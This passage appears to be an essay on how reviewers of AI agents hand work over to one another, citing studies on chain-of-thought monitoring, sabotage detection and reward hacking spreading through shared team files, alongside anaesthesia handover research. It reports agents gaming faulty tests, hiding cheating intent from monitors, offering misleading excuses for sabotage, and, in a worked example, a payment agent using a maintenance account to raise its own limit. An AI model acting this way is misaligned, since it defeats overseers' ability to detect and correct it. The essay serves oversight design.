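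Cognition's code reviewer starts from a clean context for similar reasons. It has to work out what the code does from the code alone, so it can question an insecure design even if the user asked for it. It also works without hours of accumulated text in its context. UT Austin's course slides treat these benefits separately: a reviewer that didn't choose the design has no decision of its own to defend, and old tool logs don't compete for its attention.

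ZenML reports that this reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and that about 58% of them are severe. This shows that a second look is worth having, but not whether withholding the history helped, because there is no figure for a reviewer that had it. Cognition then has the coding agent, which knows what the user asked for, filter out reported bugs that would lead it out of scope or against the user's instructions.

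Two studies from 2025 compared AI reviewers with and without the author's reasoning, and the results were mixed. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a model monitor an AI agent for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. The agent often wrote in its reasoning that it meant to cheat, but when the researchers trained it to satisfy the monitor, it learned to keep cheating without writing down the intention.

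*CoT Red-Handed* (2025), by Arnav, Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues, tested agents instructed to sabotage their work. Letting a monitor read the agents' reasoning raised detection of subtle sabotage by up to 27 percentage points. When the sabotage was more obvious, the reasoning sometimes lowered detection because it contained plausible excuses that misled the monitor.

The best arrangement with every model and task in the study was to score the reasoning and the finished work separately and then combine the two scores. This is close to what the forensic laboratories do, since the excuse can't influence the score for the work.

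A fresh start also makes a review less independent if every reviewer is a copy of the same model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Agents working separately can still find different things from a group that shares its findings. Anthropic had one group of agents search software for security flaws while sharing their findings on a forum, and had other agents search alone. The group found 266 flaws and the lone agents found 21. The group missed nine of those 21, despite using about four times as many tokens. Some of the difference arose because the two sets of agents searched partly different areas of the code.

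### A teammate's accepted cheat

Earlier verdicts can affect what an agent does as well as what it notices. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

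When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed what teammates had submitted and whether it had been accepted. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested, though its strength varied. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So a team's choice of model can matter more than what it puts in the shared file.

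The recorded verdict accounted for much of the copying. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the file labelled it as accepted than when it was labelled as rejected or had no label. Adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an honest agent warned the team in a chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was labelled as accepted.

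But removing the verdict isn't enough. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. The file contained a method that worked, regardless of the reviewer's verdict. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would help. For oversight, the loss would outweigh the benefit unless the reviewers kept a copy, since they need that evidence.

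Vaid also looked at whether the effect carries over to a new problem with an empty file. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The handoff shrank the gap from 38 points to 7, so in this case the loss was helpful.

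These agents were doing the work rather than reviewing it, so it is only a reasonable guess that a reviewer who reads three days of "account use normal" would treat the verdict as permission in much the same way. Even if that guess is wrong, early verdicts call for caution, because in an information cascade even perfectly rational reviewers stop using their own evidence.

### Changing anaesthetists during an operation

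Changing reviewers can lose context but can also catch mistakes, and the studies above mostly measure only one of these effects. Researchers can measure the net effect in anaesthesia, because hospitals record what happens to the patients afterwards.

In *Association Between Handover of Anesthesia Care and Adverse Postoperative Outcomes*, Jones, Cherry and colleagues (2018) studied the records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario between 2009 and 2015. In 5,941 of the operations (1.9%), the first anaesthetist handed over completely to another. Within 30 days, 44% of these patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the other patients.

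Patients whose anaesthetist changed also differed in other ways, such as the kind of operation they had. After adjusting for the recorded differences, Jones and colleagues still found a gap of 6.8 percentage points in bad outcomes. If the handovers caused this gap, they led to one extra bad outcome for about every 15 handovers.

Four years later, a trial found no such effect. Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care*, randomly assigned 1,817 patients at 12 German centres either to a complete handover or to one anaesthetist throughout. The patients were seriously ill and having major surgery expected to last at least two hours. Within 30 days, 30% of the handover group and 33% of the others had died, been readmitted or had a serious complication.

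That difference could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from 6.8 points fewer bad outcomes with a handover to 1.9 points more. The trial therefore doesn't show that handovers help. They could cause a small amount of harm, but the trial rules out harm as large as the Ontario figure for patients and hospitals like these.

Both results can be right. The Ontario study found that patients who had a handover did worse than similar-looking patients who didn't, whereas the trial assigned handovers at random. Records can't capture everything that makes an operation likely to run past the end of a shift, and some of those things are also bad for the patient.

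A modest amount of trouble that the records don't show could produce the whole gap. Suppose one operation in ten runs into such trouble, and that this raises the chance of a bad outcome from 26% to 60%. Suppose too that three in ten of the operations with a handover are troubled, because troubled operations last longer and so are more likely to include one. Bad outcomes would then follow 36.2% of operations with a handover and about 29.4% of the rest, a gap of 6.8 points, even if handovers did no harm. These numbers are invented, but the real gap shrank by more than half when Jones and colleagues adjusted for what the records showed, so it's quite possible that unrecorded differences account for the remainder.

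The handovers may also have differed. In Ontario they were rare, and a handover made because someone has to leave during a difficult operation may go worse than one that everybody expects. The German trial can't rule this out, because it tested handovers that the staff expected. A difference of about zero could also result if handovers harmed some patients while a fresh anaesthetist saved others, as Cooper's incidents suggest.

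I'd be wary of taking the trial as good news for notes.

An anaesthetist who takes over from a colleague has the patient, the monitors and the chart in front of her, and she can ask her colleague questions in person. She has the record and the conversation as well as fresh eyes. A reviewer who gets half a page of notes from someone who has gone home has much less to work with.

### Examine first, then read the notes

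These results suggest that the next reviewer should examine the new material and write down what she makes of it before reading what earlier reviewers concluded. She can consult the record throughout.

In the payment case, the fourth reviewer starts with the day's log, the rules the agent must follow and any stop that is still in force. She doesn't yet know whether her colleagues trust the agent. She finds in the log that the agent used a maintenance account to raise its own payment limit, and she writes that she can't tell why it has access to that account.

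Next she searches the week's logs for the account's name and finds two more commands, both from day one and each following a refusal. She can now see a pattern that nobody could see from one day alone. The search takes about a minute, whereas reading the three earlier logs in full might take her all day.

The fourth reviewer opens the notes only after she has searched the log. If she had read "account use normal" first, she might never have searched. Now she can see what the first reviewer was looking at when she wrote that, and that she couldn't have known about the limit. If the first reviewer is available, the fourth can call her and ask whether anyone checked with finance.

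The next reviewer needs the facts and restrictions that let her act safely before she begins her examination, but opinions about the agent or the patient can wait. A restriction has to come first even though it reveals that somebody was suspicious. The agent keeps paying suppliers while she reads, so she can't wait until the afternoon to learn that it must not use the maintenance account. She needs to know about a patient's allergy just as early.

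The order doesn't help if the change to the limit looks routine to her, because she would have no reason to search. If the notes also leave out the retries, the agent carries on. The company could require a search of the whole record whenever an agent changes its own permissions. That would catch this case, but like any line on a form, the requirement covers only what somebody foresaw.

No study has tested this whole procedure on reviewers who take over from one another. The separate scoring in *CoT Red-Handed* comes closest, but it covered single pieces of code rather than a week of logs. The procedure takes little extra effort when the record is searchable, but when it isn't, as with a thick paper chart, a reviewer may have to read the notes early to find what she needs.

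If she changes her mind after reading the notes, she leaves her first view in place and adds the reason for the change. The fifth reviewer can then see which of her conclusions came from the log and which came from her colleagues.
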